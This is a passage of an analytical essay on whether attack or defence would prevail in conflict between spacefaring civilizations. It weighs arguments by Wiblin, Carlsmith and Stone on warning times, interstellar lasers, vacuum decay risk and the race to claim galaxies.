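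Wiblin concludes that even an agent that wants only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. In the earlier terms, kd is far larger than q, so conquest is not worthwhile. The model covers two equally advanced civilizations that have each prepared for war. Wiblin takes the model from an essay by Beren Millidge, so the two accounts amount to one argument.

Cosmic expansion gives stronger protection. Physics limits how much of the universe a spacefaring civilization can influence, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this part the "affectable universe". Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together in groups, but the space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. *A Cosmic Archipelago*, a history of ideas about multiple universes, quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who foresaw in 1931 that the universe would become "virtually a number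 of disconnected universes". Once two groups are disconnected, neither can attack the other by any means, and k no longer matters. Expansion does not protect galaxies in the same group, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, from each other.

### Short warnings and fixed targets

The defender's advantage shrinks as the attacker gets closer. The warning time is the gap between the arrival of the light that reveals a projectile and the arrival of the projectile itself, which travels only slightly slower. The table is for a defender who spots the projectile as soon as its light arrives.

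| Distance when first visible | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 1 light-hour | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |

Lasers give no warning. Wiblin describes a civilization that combines the light of many stars into a beam of 10^35 watts. The Earth would fly apart after absorbing about 10^32 joules, which such a beam would deliver in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but these figures imply a millisecond.) The anonymous critic replies that beams spread. By the standard formula, infrared light sent from Andromeda by a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a spot about 58 million kilometres across when it arrived. But overlapping beams of this width that totalled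 10^35 watts would still destroy the Earth within a day.

The attacker's main difficulty is aiming. An attacker in Andromeda sees a target in our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach it. If the target is a space habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second just after the observed light leaves it, then by the time the beam arrives it will be about 1,000 times as far from its predicted position as the Earth is from the Sun (ignoring gravity). If the attacker is at the nearest star, the same change shifts the habitat by only about 265,000 kilometres, less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The argument for defence is therefore much weaker between neighbouring stars than between galaxies.

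Stars and planets cannot be moved out of the way of an attack, so Wiblin's well-prepared defender takes its stars apart for fuel and spreads its population over billions of habitats on random orbits. This is less efficient than building around stars, and a reader of Carlsmith's talk observed that defence in effect takes a lot of resources if the most efficient structures are easy targets. If scattering halves what an agent can do with its resources, the agent has in effect lost half of them to defence, even if nobody ever attacks. Scattering also burdens some values more than others. An agent that wants as many happy people as possible can put them in moving habitats, but one that wants to preserve the Earth or leave a galaxy untouched cannot move what it cares about.

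### Weapons that need only one user

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that conflict between star systems will favour attack in the long run. Countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, and Stone expects destructive power to exceed every defence once technology reaches its limits. The argument extrapolates from a single planet, where missiles cross the whole battlefield in half an hour. It is more convincing for weapons that spread by themselves.

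Vacuum decay is the clearest example. The fields that fill space may not be in their lowest-energy state. If a small region dropped into a lower one, the change would spread outwards at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Physicists' calculations suggest that this is extremely unlikely to happen naturally, even over cosmic timescales. Nobody knows whether an advanced civilization could trigger it. Stone guesses there is a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible at all. The destroyers whom no alliance can deter are the most likely to use it, since it leaves nothing to capture.

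Stone then argues that if many independent star systems could start such a disaster, one eventually will. If a million systems each had a one in a billion chance of doing so per century, the chance that at least one would is about 0.1 percent per century and more than 99.99 percent over a million years. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the danger never fades. If the chance per century halved every 10,000 years, the total chance would never exceed about 18 percent.

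One reply to Stone suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some settlers permanently out of danger. A bubble expanding at light speed would still catch a probe unless cosmic expansion carried the probe out of reach first. For example, a bubble that starts a million years after a probe leaves at 90 percent of light speed would catch it about nine million years later. The same reply says that the Milky Way's group of galaxies will be isolated from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. Another reply argues that settlers can defend themselves against self-replicating machines, and that many of the other disasters on Stone's list depend on doubtful physics.

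Stone would ban interstellar travel until a system of government exists that can watch for every such danger and travel with the settlers or ahead of them. Stone admits that these requirements come close to a description of God. The follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone, 2026), returns to possible solutions and calls the problem the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis", a name taken from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

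### An estimate of 80 percent

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defence at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locust-like agents unrestrained might lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The commenter argued that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can defend a site with a small fraction of its resources.

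Carlsmith is more doubtful. He says in the talk that he often speaks with people who are confident that defence wins in space, and that their confidence surprises him, though he claims no expertise in the physics of settlement. The 80 percent figure is a guess informed by physics, not the result of a calculation or experiment. Physics shows that crossing space takes enormous energy, but it is much less help in predicting how well future agents will hide, aim or deceive.

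Going from an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage to an expected loss of 20 percent also assumes that locust-like agents take everything if attack has the advantage and nothing if defence does. The reader also defined "defence" narrowly, leaving out vacuum decay, which the same reader thought about 40 percent likely to be achievable. If there were an even chance that someone would use vacuum decay wherever it was possible, it would remove, on average, another fifth of what was left, raising the expected loss from 20 to 36 percent.

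### The race for unclaimed territory

Easy defence protects what an agent already holds, but at the start of settlement nobody holds the distant galaxies. Wiblin argues that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years could permanently fix the division of resources. A high k therefore makes arriving first more important, since latecomers might still capture some territory if attack were easy.

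Suppose defence turns out to be easy, but locust-like agents have already claimed 30 percent of all territory, leaving 70 percent for the others. With an estimated 80 percent chance that defence is easy, and assuming the others lose everything if attack has the advantage, their expected loss is 44 percent instead of 20 percent.

The race also puts agents that stop to think at a disadvantage. Without rivals, an agent that can reach 10 billion light-years in every direction loses only about 0.00003 percent of that volume by leaving 1,000 years late. But if a rival with equally fast ships leaves on time, the late agent finds every site along their shared routes taken. Shulman's patient settlers could avoid this by launching at once and deciding later what to do with the territory. Agents that first want to work out whether settlement is safe, or how to prevent vacuum decay, can't do the same.

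Two groups that reach the same galaxy at about the same time may still have to fight for it. They would fight across the distances between stars, which allow only short warnings, before either had built sensors or scattered its population. So even if defence is almost unbeatable between mature galaxies, k could be low during the years that determine who owns them.

Secure defence would also protect cruel settlers. Another reader of Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if a distant colony began to cause suffering on a vast scale, nobody could stop it by force, so any rules about territory or conduct would have to be in place early. Stone notes that a slow first mission need not be final, because faster ships could overtake it and bring its settlers under a common government. Later ships could not catch up with a mission that left at close to the highest possible speed. A message could still reach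 those settlers, but nobody could force them to obey it. If their ship travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light, a message sent ten years after it left would take 90 years to reach it.
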